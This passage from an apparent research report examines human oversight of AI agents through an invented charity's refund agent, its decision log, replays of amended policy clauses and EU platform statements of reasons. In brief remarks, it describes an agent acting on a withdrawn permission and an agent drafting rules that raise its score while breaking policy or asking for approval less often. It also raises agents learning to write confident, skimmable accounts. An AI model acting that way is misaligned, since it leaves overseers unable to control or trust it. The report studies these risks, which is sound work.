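- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, and one gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers.

The researchers see these as practical ways to cope with an unmanageable amount of material. Developers were slow to understand code they hadn't written, and they had to review the agent's work again each time it corrected something. Some still checked closely when the stakes were high. One read every line because colleagues would rely on his knowledge of the code, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

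The manager could easily adopt similar habits. They might check the cited clause instead of the decision, much as a developer checks the plan instead of the code, or trust a decision because an annotating model agrees with the agent, much as a developer trusts agreement between two agents. Interviews can't measure how many errors such shortcuts let through, but the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some idea, since the code passed the supplied tests in all 71 cases. Also, twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company as the interviewers, and most delegated small tasks, which are easier to review than a night of unattended work.

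The developers' preparation may matter more than their reviewing. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening once a problem was visible. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

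An approved text plays a similar role to a plan, so the manager may prevent more errors by clarifying the starting date in clause 4 than she would catch by reading refunds. The finding about risky moments also supports phrasing digest entries as questions.

### Ways to keep a reviewer alert

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects measures that might help people stay critical. It is a position paper, so it draws on earlier research and doesn't test the measures.

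One method is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the agent's. This counters anchoring, the tendency to agree with a recommendation seen before forming one's own view. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing people to think first can reduce overreliance, although Mitchell and colleagues note that users may like such systems less. For decision 117, the digest could show the manager the amount and all three dates but hide the agent's action and clause. As with a reviewing model, this would expose the ambiguity only if she and the agent count from different dates. Because this method is slow, she might use it only for the ten entries the digest samples at random.

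Another measure is to plant known errors among the entries and see whether the reviewer finds them. A planted error might also make her read the next entries more carefully, but Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that this effect would be brief. When a task with a hidden error came right after one in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 errors. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed between the two groups, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds, reviewers are likely to miss errors in a typical log, where most entries are correct.

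Planted errors are more promising as a measurement. If the digest contains one each morning and the manager finds 12 of the first 20, her true detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%. Even with so wide a range, she would know not to assume she finds nearly everything. The software should add planted errors only to the copy she reads, never to the decision log, and should reveal each one before she acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when an employer runs such tests on staff, the tests amount to workplace surveillance and reviewers may start working towards the score.

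Telling people what they missed might help too. After three tasks, participants in the programming experiment saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% after it, while their average confidence hardly changed. But everyone received the feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

The evidence for rotating reviewers and limiting the length of a session is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with breaks, to protect against fatigue. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers refused fewer of them as a session went on, which supports short sessions. But shorter sessions can't help much if a reviewer already misses most errors at the start.

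When reviewers rotate, a colleague who reads the digest on alternate days hasn't grown used to the agent's habits and may read clause 4 differently, which would reveal the ambiguity. But beginners found far fewer errors than skilled programmers, so a volunteer who knows little about refunds could miss errors despite being a fresh reader. A second reviewer also needs the authority to question the agent and a reason to do so. Reviewers whose targets depend on closing refunds quickly have a reason not to question it.

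### Is checking afterwards real oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. As the agent does more of the work, the person gets less practice at it. Most decisions need no correction, so quick approval becomes a habit, and the person is least prepared when a rare and serious error occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation. It could get worse with AI agents if developers train them on the approvals of tired reviewers, because the agents may learn to write confident accounts that are easy to skim.

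They also argue that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so people need to assess an agent's actions while it runs. A log that the manager opens in the morning cannot meet that requirement.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and richer logs would solve the problem. But they point out that using a log requires the same abilities that have weakened in reviewers, and that explanations can be wrong and can anchor a reviewer's judgment. No interface can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or failure to understand the work.

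The argument is plausible for a single session, given how many errors people miss and how confident they remain. The claim that abilities decline over months has less support, since it rests largely on people's own reports and on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. In the programming experiment, frequent users of agents did no worse at finding errors than other participants, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the three works are not independent.

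Others count later review as legitimate oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists batch review alongside approval checkpoints and live monitoring. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that delegating broadly and recovering in time may be more effective than delegating little and inspecting nothing. Even Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions in batches. The remaining disagreement is largely about which actions can be left for later review.

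*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) divides actions by their consequences. Software may log low-risk steps for someone to verify later, while high-impact actions, such as sending money or deleting data, generally need a preview or approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes judging oversight by whether people detect problems, intervene well and restore a safe state, rather than by whether an approval button exists.

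By that standard, the charity's morning review can count as oversight of small refunds, because each loss is limited and the manager can still correct how the charity handles later requests. The review can't protect a volunteer whose personal data has already left the charity, so the manager has to approve emails under clause 7 before they are sent.

Even for refunds, she might find about one of the night's four wrong decisions. This estimate assumes that the digest includes two of them and that she recognises errors as often as participants did in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who identified 13 of 24 wrong answers.

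## Can the reviewer correct the text, and does the agent then change?

When the manager of the invented charity finds a wrong decision, she may not need to amend the approved text. The agent may have received wrong facts or failed to follow a clear clause, and new wording would not fix either problem.

### Finding the cause of a bad decision

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written policy. In an alignment failure, it follows the written policy, but the organisation wanted something else. They express a policy gap formally, as the set of cases where the two differ:

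Gap = {(σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a)}

Here σ is the situation, a is an action, π_spec is the verdict of the written policy (permit or deny), and π_req is the verdict the organisation wants. In each of these cases, an agent that followed the written policy perfectly would reach the wrong verdict. The definition assumes that the written policy gives one verdict per case. Clause 4 gives two for decision 117, so it needs amending even if the agent happened to pick the reading the manager intended.

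The table applies this distinction to variants of decision 117, all invented.

| Cause | What the log and other records show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The entry gives delivery as 9 August, but the carrier's record gives 2 August | Correct the data source and decide the request again |
| Clause never supplied | The software sent the agent an old version, or a text without clause 4 | Repair the software that supplies the text |
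| Misread clause | The clause specifies delivery, but the agent counted from the order | Add an example, and test the agent on similar cases |
| Ignored clause | The agent calculated 41 days since delivery, noted the limit of 30 and paid anyway | Enforce the limit in a policy engine |
| Policy gap | The facts are right and the agent's reading is defensible, but the manager wanted another result, or the clause allows two | Amend the clause |

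The manager should check the causes in this order, because a wrong fact can make a correct reading look like a mistake. She also needs a field that records the text the agent received, which was missing from the full entry for decision 117. The software that supplies the text should write this field, since an agent can cite version 3 without having received clause 4.

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often an amendment would help. In it, a small open model with 12 billion parameters served simulated airline and retail customers, opening policy documents when needed, and then diagnosed its own failed conversations. It attributed 56% of the failures to guidance that was missing, unclear or in a document it had never opened, and the other 44% to not following clear guidance that it had read. A small model's diagnosis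 of its own errors may be unreliable, but the split suggests that better wording would leave many errors unfixed.

The researchers then compared new written rules with further training. On airline tasks the agent had never solved, it succeeded in 27% of attempts with the new rules and 5% with training alone. But the agent was more consistent after training. On tasks it had always solved before, it still succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 87% to 93% with the new rules. Most charities can't retrain a model, so the policy engine is the more realistic remedy when an agent ignores a clause.

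### Amending clause 4 and replaying the night

Suppose the manager finds decision 117 in her digest. She meant 30 days from delivery, so she drafts "within 30 days from delivery".

Before approving the draft, she runs a replay. Software gives the agent the night's 200 cases again, with the same emails, orders and dates, but with the draft in place of version 3. The payment and email tools are disconnected. Five decisions change (all details invented):

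| Decision | Facts at the time of the request | Under version 3 | Under the draft | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Ordered 36 days earlier, delivered 27 days earlier | Refused | Refunded | Yes |
| 88 | Ordered 33 days earlier, delivered 21 days earlier | Refused | Refunded | Yes |
| 152 | Ordered 41 days earlier, delivered 12 days earlier | Refused | Refunded | Yes |
| 64 | Download bought 3 days earlier, no delivery date | Refunded | Refused | No |
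| 170 | Download bought 12 days earlier, no delivery date | Refunded | Refused | No |

Decision 117 stays the same because the agent had already counted from delivery in that case. In the first three rows, from the same night, it had counted from the order for other buyers. The manager might never have learned this from the digest, which left out 165 decisions.

The last two rows show a fault in her draft. Downloads have no delivery date, so the agent could not confirm that the requests were in time. The longer version of clause 4 suggested earlier would have sent both requests to her, but she would then have to decide every download refund herself. She changes the draft to "within 30 days from delivery, or from purchase for downloads" and replays the night again. Now only the three intended decisions change.

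She approves this wording, and the system stores it as version 4 with her name and the time. The next morning, she checks that every new refund entry cites version 4 and reads the entries for late deliveries and downloads. If an entry still cites version 3, some part of the software has kept an old copy. She also has to pay the three buyers whom the agent refused, since the amendment affects only later decisions.

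The replay reduces the number of decisions she needs to look at from 200 to five, but it has three weaknesses.

First, some decisions may change by chance. Zhang and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the simulated customer to its least random setting, but conversations still did not repeat exactly. So they ran each task six times with the old rules and six times with the new ones, and kept a batch of edits only if it produced at least four more successes. In simulations, this test let through 31% of batches that had no effect, but almost never a seriously harmful one. The charity could replay the night three times under each version, which would take 1,200 runs, or six nights' worth of decisions.

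Second, a replay covers only the cases that arose on the chosen night. If refund requests for downloads came in on one night in ten, a replay of a single random night would have a 90% chance of missing the first draft's fault. The charity should therefore keep a permanent set of unusual cases and replay them with every amendment.

Third, the stored record may lack information that the agent would look up under the new wording. If the agent never asked the carrier for a delivery date that night, the replay can't supply one.

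### Whether new wording changes behaviour

The experiment by Choi and colleagues is the closest test of whether an agent follows a corrected policy. It used a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In some tasks, the benchmark's answer key contradicted its written policy. Choi and colleagues treated the answer key as what the organisation wanted and the policy as flawed.

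They found three kinds of gap:

- **Ambiguous scope.** The policy allowed insured travellers a full refund for "health or weather reasons". The agent took this as a complete list, but the answer key also accepted other unforeseen reasons.
- **A missing exception.** The shop's policy allowed exchanges only for a different version of a product. It did not provide for a customer who received a broken chair and wanted the same chair.
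- **A false condition.** The airline's policy offered compensation to customers who complained of a delay and wanted to change or cancel their flight. The airline was supposed to compensate delayed customers whether or not they changed anything.

The agent attempted each flawed task once, received feedback, and then attempted three variations: a simpler version, one with a different customer, and one with added complications. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the feedback and revised the agent's notes on how to apply the policy. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a precise clarification of each gap. The table shows the results for the airline, with Gemini 3 Pro also serving as the agent.

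| What the agent had to go on | Success in a single attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed policy alone | 1% | 0% |
| Model-written notes after "pass" or "fail" | 31% | 0% |
| Model-written notes after a statement of what the agent should have done | 74% | 48% |
| A clarification written by the researchers | 90% | 87% |

The last row is the best evidence that a person's amendment can change what an agent does. A few sentences of corrected policy raised success from 1% to 90%, while performance on the benchmark's original tasks stayed about the same. The model-written notes raised success to 74%, which is 82% of that gain. But they were much less dependable over four attempts, which matters because the charity's agent has to handle the same kind of refund correctly every time.

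The second row is a warning about unexplained feedback. If the manager marks decision 64 as "wrong" without saying why, neither a model nor a colleague can tell which clause she objects to.

The test was small, with the 21 airline variations coming from seven flawed tasks and the nine shop variations from three. The variations also came straight after the feedback. Researchers who had already analysed the gaps wrote the clarifications, so the 90% doesn't show what a busy charity manager would achieve.

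An agent may also depend less on its text than its owner thinks. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt. The model's success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points in the airline tasks but by only 4.4 in the shop tasks. The shop's rules may have resembled what the model would have done anyway, as with the 30-day refund custom that a swap test can expose.

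### Rules that software executes

In *Kintsugi*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested edits to a structured set of rules that ordinary software carries out. The tasks included simulated household chores, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. After each round of failures, a language model proposed small changes to the rules. For example, if the agent kept trying to put an object into a closed cabinet, the model could propose a rule to open the cabinet first. Software accepted only edits that improved results on the failed tasks without worsening results on a protected set of other tasks.

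The system started with no task rules and accepted 13 in three rounds. The first round raised success on one group of chores from 0 of 41 to 41 of 41. The second did the same for a group of 18, and the third for a group of 75. No round reduced success on chores that the system could already do.

The researchers then gave the finished rules to a language model, to see whether it would do as well as the software.

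| Who applied the rules | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Software, executing the rules directly | 100% |
| A language model that could query the rules through tools | 97.8% |
| A language model that read the rules in its prompt | 50% |
| A language model without the rules | 39.5% |

Reading the rules raised the language model's score by only about ten points. The comparison may be unfair to the model, because the researchers designed the rules for software to run, not for a model to read. The result still suggests that the charity should not assume an agent will follow a clause correctly just because the clause in its prompt is correct.

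This strengthens the case for a policy engine for clause 4. It provides little evidence about clauses 7 and 9, because household chores have a definite goal that software can check.

### Repairs that break other decisions

The two refused downloads are regressions, decisions that were right before a change and wrong after it. Choi and colleagues recorded one in their airline tests. After feedback about travel insurance, the model broadened its note on which reasons for cancelling qualified. The agent then handled the variations correctly but also approved a customer who had simply chosen to cancel. A second correction separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The manager should likewise expect to amend some clauses more than once.

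Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, measured how often repairs have this effect. Their system decides whether an agent's action should go ahead, using rules that software executes. If G_old and G_new are the decisions under the old and new rules, the regressions are:

Reg = {(e, y) : G_old(e) = y and G_new(e) ≠ y}

Here e is a case and y is its correct decision. At the charity, the manager's first draft had two regressions, decisions 64 and 170. A replay can list which decisions changed, but the definition requires somebody to know the correct decision, so the manager has to judge which changes are wrong.

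The test used batches of recorded agent actions from three safety benchmarks. After each batch, the system received the correct decisions for half of the actions. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then proposed up to 30 sets of changes to the rules. Software rejected any set in which two rules could give opposite answers to the same case. It scored each remaining set on how well it repaired old errors and how well it preserved correct decisions, then chose the set whose lower score was highest.

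By the end, 3.8% of the initially correct decisions had become wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for four other methods that also learned from feedback. If the 3.8% rate applied to the charity's 196 correct decisions, about seven would become wrong, though the VEPA figure reflects many rounds of changes rather than a single amendment.

VEPA also delays new rules. With its default settings, a rule takes effect only after it has agreed with 13 known decisions and contradicted none, or with about 32 if it has contradicted one. Nguyen and colleagues admit that this evidence makes a rule look somewhat better than it is, because the cases that inspired the rule also count in its favour. The charity has the same problem if the manager drafts an amendment from one night's cases and tests it on the same cases, so she should also replay a second night.

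Feedback from a person will be sparse and sometimes wrong. VEPA's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 when VEPA received the answers to half of the cases and 0.79 when it received the answers to 5%. For the charity, 5% would be ten decisions a night. When the researchers reversed one in ten of the answers VEPA received, the score was 0.81. These scores cover only the cases to which an active rule applied.

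The system's rule language can cause a problem very similar to the one with downloads. If a case has no delivery date, the software records the value as "unknown" and treats it like any other value. Suppose a programmer writes clause 4 as "refuse if the time since delivery is not in the list of 0 to 30 days". "Unknown" isn't in that list, so the software refuses the refund unless the programmer adds it. The system also has a fixed set of fields, so an amendment could mention downloads only if somebody had already created a field for product type.

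### Longer texts and learned rule sets

Each repair tends to make the text longer. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two rounds of added rules lengthened the policy documents by 69% for the shop and 83% for the airline. They cite 2025 work by Du and colleagues and by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, which found that models follow instructions less well as the text gets longer and the number of instructions grows. The decline begins well before the text exceeds what the model can process.

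One response is to show the agent only the clauses it needs. Choi and colleagues let the agent look up relevant notes during a conversation, and it did only slightly worse than when it saw all of them. But dividing a text can separate rules that depend on each other. When Zhang and colleagues split the airline policy into separate documents without changing the wording, success dropped by 11.5 points and did not recover until the system added rules to compensate.

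With twelve short clauses, the charity should probably keep the whole text in view. The evidence doesn't show how many clauses would be too many for this, but the charity could find out for its own agent by replaying the permanent test cases each time the text grows.

Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show in *MAC* how models can develop a short rule set from examples. The task, marking private information in documents, is close to the judgement that clause 7 requires. The system used four language models. One applied the current rules, and another examined the errors and decided whether to add, change or remove a rule. A third wrote new rules, and a fourth edited old ones. The system kept a change if it improved the score on the documents just processed.

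The resulting sets had an average of nine rules, written in plain language. One rule for legal documents was to mark specific dates of personal events, such as "22 August 2003", but not vague ones, such as "on a day in June". Changing these rules changes the model's output without retraining it.

A manager might read the medical rules, find them sensible and not realize how poorly they worked. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the largest model scored 26.7 on medical documents, 45.5 on financial ones and 67.3 on legal ones. The best ready-made detection tool in the comparison scored lower, at 12.0, 44.7 and 57.3, but the test used only 16 documents of each type. Thareja and colleagues concede that they did not test whether people can audit the rules, and that rules may interact in unexpected ways as a set grows.

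### When the agent consults its past decisions

The charity might let its agent look up similar past cases so that it treats buyers consistently. This is another way an old reading of clause 4 could survive the amendment.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured the influence of such cases. They wrote requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the online game shop Steam. They kept 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some attempts and denied in others. The model saw each request alongside the rules and three almost identical past cases. The researchers then switched the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" and changed nothing else.

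Changing the marked outcome of the past cases from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. In one example, DeepSeek was instructed to decide by applying the written criteria, and a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its main advertised feature. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied and in all six when they were marked as approved.

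The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded outcomes, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower beside past cases that deserved approval than beside those that deserved denial. One explanation is that a doubtful request looks weaker next to strong ones.

Recorded outcomes had a much smaller effect in other conditions, about 9 points when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy and 4 points when most requests were not close calls. The results were inconclusive for simple calculations, such as counting days against a limit.

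Yao and colleagues kept the rules fixed, so they did not test what happens after an amendment. Decisions 31, 88 and 152 are still in the charity's log as refusals. When another late-delivered order comes in, the agent may retrieve all three and refuse again, even while citing version 4. Past decisions may influence the agent only weakly on clause 4, which now requires only a calculation, and more strongly on clause 9, where more cases are close calls.

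The researchers tried having a model decide each past case afresh before showing it. They deliberately reversed a quarter of the stored outcomes and aimed to cut the resulting shift in decisions by at least 70%, but estimated a cut of only 31% to 50%. The checking model's errors account for part of the shortfall. In a later analysis that set those errors aside, the shift fell from about 18 points to 6 or less. Simply hiding the old outcomes reduced it to about 3 points.

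The charity has an easier option. Each entry records the version of the text, so after an amendment the charity can stop the agent from retrieving cases decided under the old clause until somebody has replayed them. The original entries should stay in the log because the manager may still need them.

The agent's own summaries can also preserve an outdated permission. In one of Chu's cases, approval to rename a folder was withdrawn, and the agent acted without permission in 8 of 12 runs with the original summary and 1 of 12 with neutral filler instead. It is therefore safest to introduce version 4 between two nights' work and restart the agent without its earlier summaries.

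### Texts the charity can amend and texts it cannot

The charity's agent runs under at least two written texts. Software supplies the approved text each time the agent works, and the model's developer used another text in training, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave.

| Text | Who can amend it | How the change reaches the agent |
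|---|---|---|
| The charity's approved text | The manager | Software supplies the new version, tonight if she wishes |
| A coded version of a clause | A programmer, with the manager's approval | The policy engine loads the new code |
| A developer's text used in training | The developer | The developer trains a model on the new text, and the charity switches to that model |

The manager can read the developer's text and send comments, but she can't change it. She also can't be sure that a model behaves as the current published version describes, because the developer may have trained it on an earlier version or the training may have worked imperfectly. If the agent refuses to send a lawful but blunt reminder to a supplier, it may keep refusing because of its training, however the twelve clauses are amended.

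Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the two kinds of text serve different purposes. They trained their small model with the new rules in its prompt, then removed the rules. On airline tasks that required calculating fees and prices, the trained model did hardly any better than before. Training had made it more consistent but hadn't taught it the facts in the rules. This is a reason for the charity to keep amounts and dates in a text it can edit. The study tested only one small model in two simulated businesses, so it can't show whether larger models would behave the same way.

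### Letting the agent draft amendments

Choi and colleagues argue that when correcting a policy, finding the clause at fault and working out how to fix it is harder than rewriting the text. An agent has an advantage here because it can compare all 200 cases in minutes. It might have noticed the downloads before the manager did and suggested the wording that she reached only on her second attempt.

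The main objection is that the agent and the reviewer may disagree about what counts as an improvement. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the score depended only on the final records and on what the agent told the customer, so a rule that skipped a required confirmation could raise the score while breaking the policy. If the charity judged its agent by the number of requests it completed, the agent could improve its results by drafting a clause 7 that required it to ask less often.

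Models also draft many rules that fail testing. In the same study, the 12-billion-parameter model proposed 220 edits. Automatic checks blocked 10. The model's own reviews blocked another 30, each because two separate reviews both found an imaginary conversation in which following the new rule would break the policy. Most of the blocked rules were too broad. The remaining edits went through the repeated runs in batches, and only 27 of 60 batches passed. Even after this testing, the researchers had to withdraw five rules, including one that extended a procedure for the cheapest tickets to other classes of travel.

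Larger models probably draft better rules. Thareja and colleagues found that their smallest model often repeated itself and added new rules when it should have edited old ones, while their largest did both much less. But testing still matters with a strong model. When Nguyen and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes take effect without the software check, the system's score fell by 0.13.

There is much less evidence about people. *Answer Engineering* (2026), a proposal for controlling models with rules that experts write, suggests sensible ways to test drafting tools but reports no results. The tests would measure how much time experts save, how many proposed rules they accept, and how many earlier cases fail after an update. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a 15-week observation, in partnership with OpenAI, of experts who wrote rules for how a model should answer questions about mental health.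 They commented on proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet, merged similar ones and voted. These specialists worked in a group, whereas a charity manager would work alone. The people without software backgrounds in Yan's experiment chose between "allow", "ask" and "never", which is far simpler than wording a clause. Whether an ordinary manager can amend a text and get the behaviour she wants is therefore largely untested.

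A reasonable arrangement is for the agent to propose wording and for separate software to replay decisions under it. The manager then judges the decisions that changed, which she understands better than the effects of a phrase. She should see the list of changes before the agent's argument for its draft, since a fluent argument could make her less critical. If she receives ten drafts every morning, she may start to approve them by habit, so the charity could let the agent draft only clauses she has marked as faulty.

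The agent should not be able to change the approved text. Zhang and colleagues protected the original policy by letting their model write only in a separate section of each document, which began with a statement that the policy took priority over any rule below it. The system by Choi and colleagues also left the written policy unchanged but stored the new interpretation in the agent's notes. At the charity, such a note could lead the agent to count the 30 days from delivery while the approved text still said only "within 30 days". The manager would see a citation of clause 4 but could not find the instruction that had decided the case. Any note that affects how the agent applies a clause therefore needs her approval and a version number, just as the clause does.

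## Where does the law already require recorded reasons, and what has that produced?

The invented charity keeps its decision log by choice, but the law requires many organisations to give reasons for individual decisions. US courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones (Brandes, *Record Sufficiency*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a fault whether or not the decision was right.

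The US rule supports logging the clause before the agent acts. If somebody questions decision 117, the charity can explain how the agent read clause 4, but it can't defend the refund by citing a better clause later.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the largest collection of recorded reasons. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must send a statement of reasons to any user whose content or account it restricts. The statement must give:

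- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
- the facts the company relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the law or the clause of its own terms that it applied, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Online platforms also send a version of each statement, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. In about September 2026, the European Commission's website listed 3.8 billion statements in 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day.

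The database form has 35 fields. Brandes compared it with ten questions that a decision record should answer and found that it allows full answers to four: what material the platform considered, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. The form has no field for why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could reproduce the decision, or how to challenge it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database omits ways to challenge a decision because they concern only the affected user.

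Audits of the database therefore don't show exactly what users receive. The statements sent to users could be more specific, but GFF, a German civil rights organisation, alleges in a complaint that TikTok gives users only generic explanations too.

### Real clauses that explain little

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of them and a law in 0.2%. Whenever Facebook cited its terms, it cited "sections 3.2". Platforms left the optional field for a link to the rule empty 99.9% of the time.

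The required field for facts was rarely more informative. Google Shopping entered the same standard text in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok wrote a short sentence in 98.5% of its statements to say that the decision followed its own investigation.

Facebook's citation may have been correct every time, but it was the same in every entry, so it gave readers no information about any particular decision.

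Brandes examined a much smaller, newer sample of one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the count was 24. The one clear exception concerned a browser extension removed for requesting two permissions, named in the statement, that it did not use. That statement connects a fact to a rule, so the developer could check it. Another platform had written "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts.

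A language model coded the statements, Brandes checked the coding, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. The sample can't give a reliable rate for the whole database, but it shows that a completed form may contain no reason.

Software that checks only a record's format won't detect this. Brandes made 164 copies of three artificial records and put one defect in each copy. The format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required field and none of the other 113, 60 of which had an important field left blank. The totals depend on which defects Brandes chose, but a similar check on the charity's log would probably confirm that every entry has a clause number without testing whether the clause fits.

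In another of Brandes's artificial records, a rule for changes made after a medical trial had started enrolling patients was applied to a change made before enrollment started. The record passed the format check, although a reader who compared its dates would find the error.

### Statements that conflict with the platforms' own reports

The most recent large audit is *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). It compares 630 million statements from eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' periodic reports, for which the Commission had just introduced a common format. All eight platforms had problems with consistency or completeness.

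The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. In principle, the two columns should match.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
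| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which figures are right, since the platforms may have counted actions differently. They also can't detect an action that a platform left out of both records. But the comparison revealed gaps that nobody could have found from the statements alone, much as checking the charity's bank statement can reveal a refund missing from the log.

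The platforms also reported automation inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X dated most decisions to the day the content appeared. They recommend clearer definitions of "fully" and "partially" automated.

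A company's reporting policy sometimes determines which rule it cites. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when content breaks both the law and their own terms, they record only the breach of their terms. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically marked such cases, which made up 28.9% of its actions under its terms. The low share of statements that cite a law therefore doesn't show how much of the restricted content was illegal.

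The charity should let an entry name more than one clause. Otherwise, when two clauses support a decision, the software's instructions might determine which one the manager sees.

### When the form invites vague answers

A platform must also assign each statement to one of seventeen categories, three of which are catch-alls. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) argues that this design may encourage vague reporting. The catch-all for "other" breaches of a platform's terms includes age restrictions and prohibited goods, which overlap with the specific categories for protecting minors and unsafe products. Any breach of a specific rule in the terms is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either category.

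Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the categories. The model used this catch-all for 21.4% of its labels, more than any specific category. But when one of the researchers labelled 75 of the passages, she agreed with only 12% of the model's uses of the catch-all. The overlap in the published form is therefore better evidence than the model's labels.

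They also apply the 99.8% figure to this catch-all category, but Kaushal and colleagues measured how often platforms cited their terms instead of a law, not how often platforms chose the catch-all.

Vague terms can also lead to vague citations. *Linking Transparency and Accountability* (Esser and Spanakis, 2025) matched TikTok's statements to clauses in its written policies and, according to Ranucci and colleagues, found that both were often broad.

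The charity should therefore avoid a catch-all clause such as "The agent must act in the charity's interests". The agent could cite it for decisions that the digest would otherwise list under "no clause found".

### Checklist reasons in US credit law

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The lender does not meet this requirement by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low.

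The regulation includes a sample form on which the lender can tick reasons such as "length of employment". If the true reason is not on the list, the lender may be tempted to tick the closest one, but the regulation states that this does not meet the requirement. The temptation grows when a model uses unusual data. For example, if a model refuses an applicant because of where they shop, the lender might tick a box about income. An agent that must choose among twelve clauses could similarly cite the closest one when none matches its true reason.

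Even if the list is accurate, the principal reason can depend on how the lender calculates it. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts at least two methods for lenders that use a scoring system. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

In a made-up example, an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for length of employment. Applicants who barely passed average 20 and 15, so compared with them, this applicant falls furthest short on income. All applicants average 18 and 24, so compared with that group, the applicant falls furthest short on length of employment. The lender could therefore name either as the main reason, depending on which average it uses. Unlike a swap test, neither comparison tests which change would have led to approval.

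The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders still owe applicants specific reasons when they use complex models, and that the sample checklist does not excuse them from this. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should confirm the status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation itself, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

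### How single cases changed Meta's rules

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about individual posts. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post. It must also respond publicly to the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

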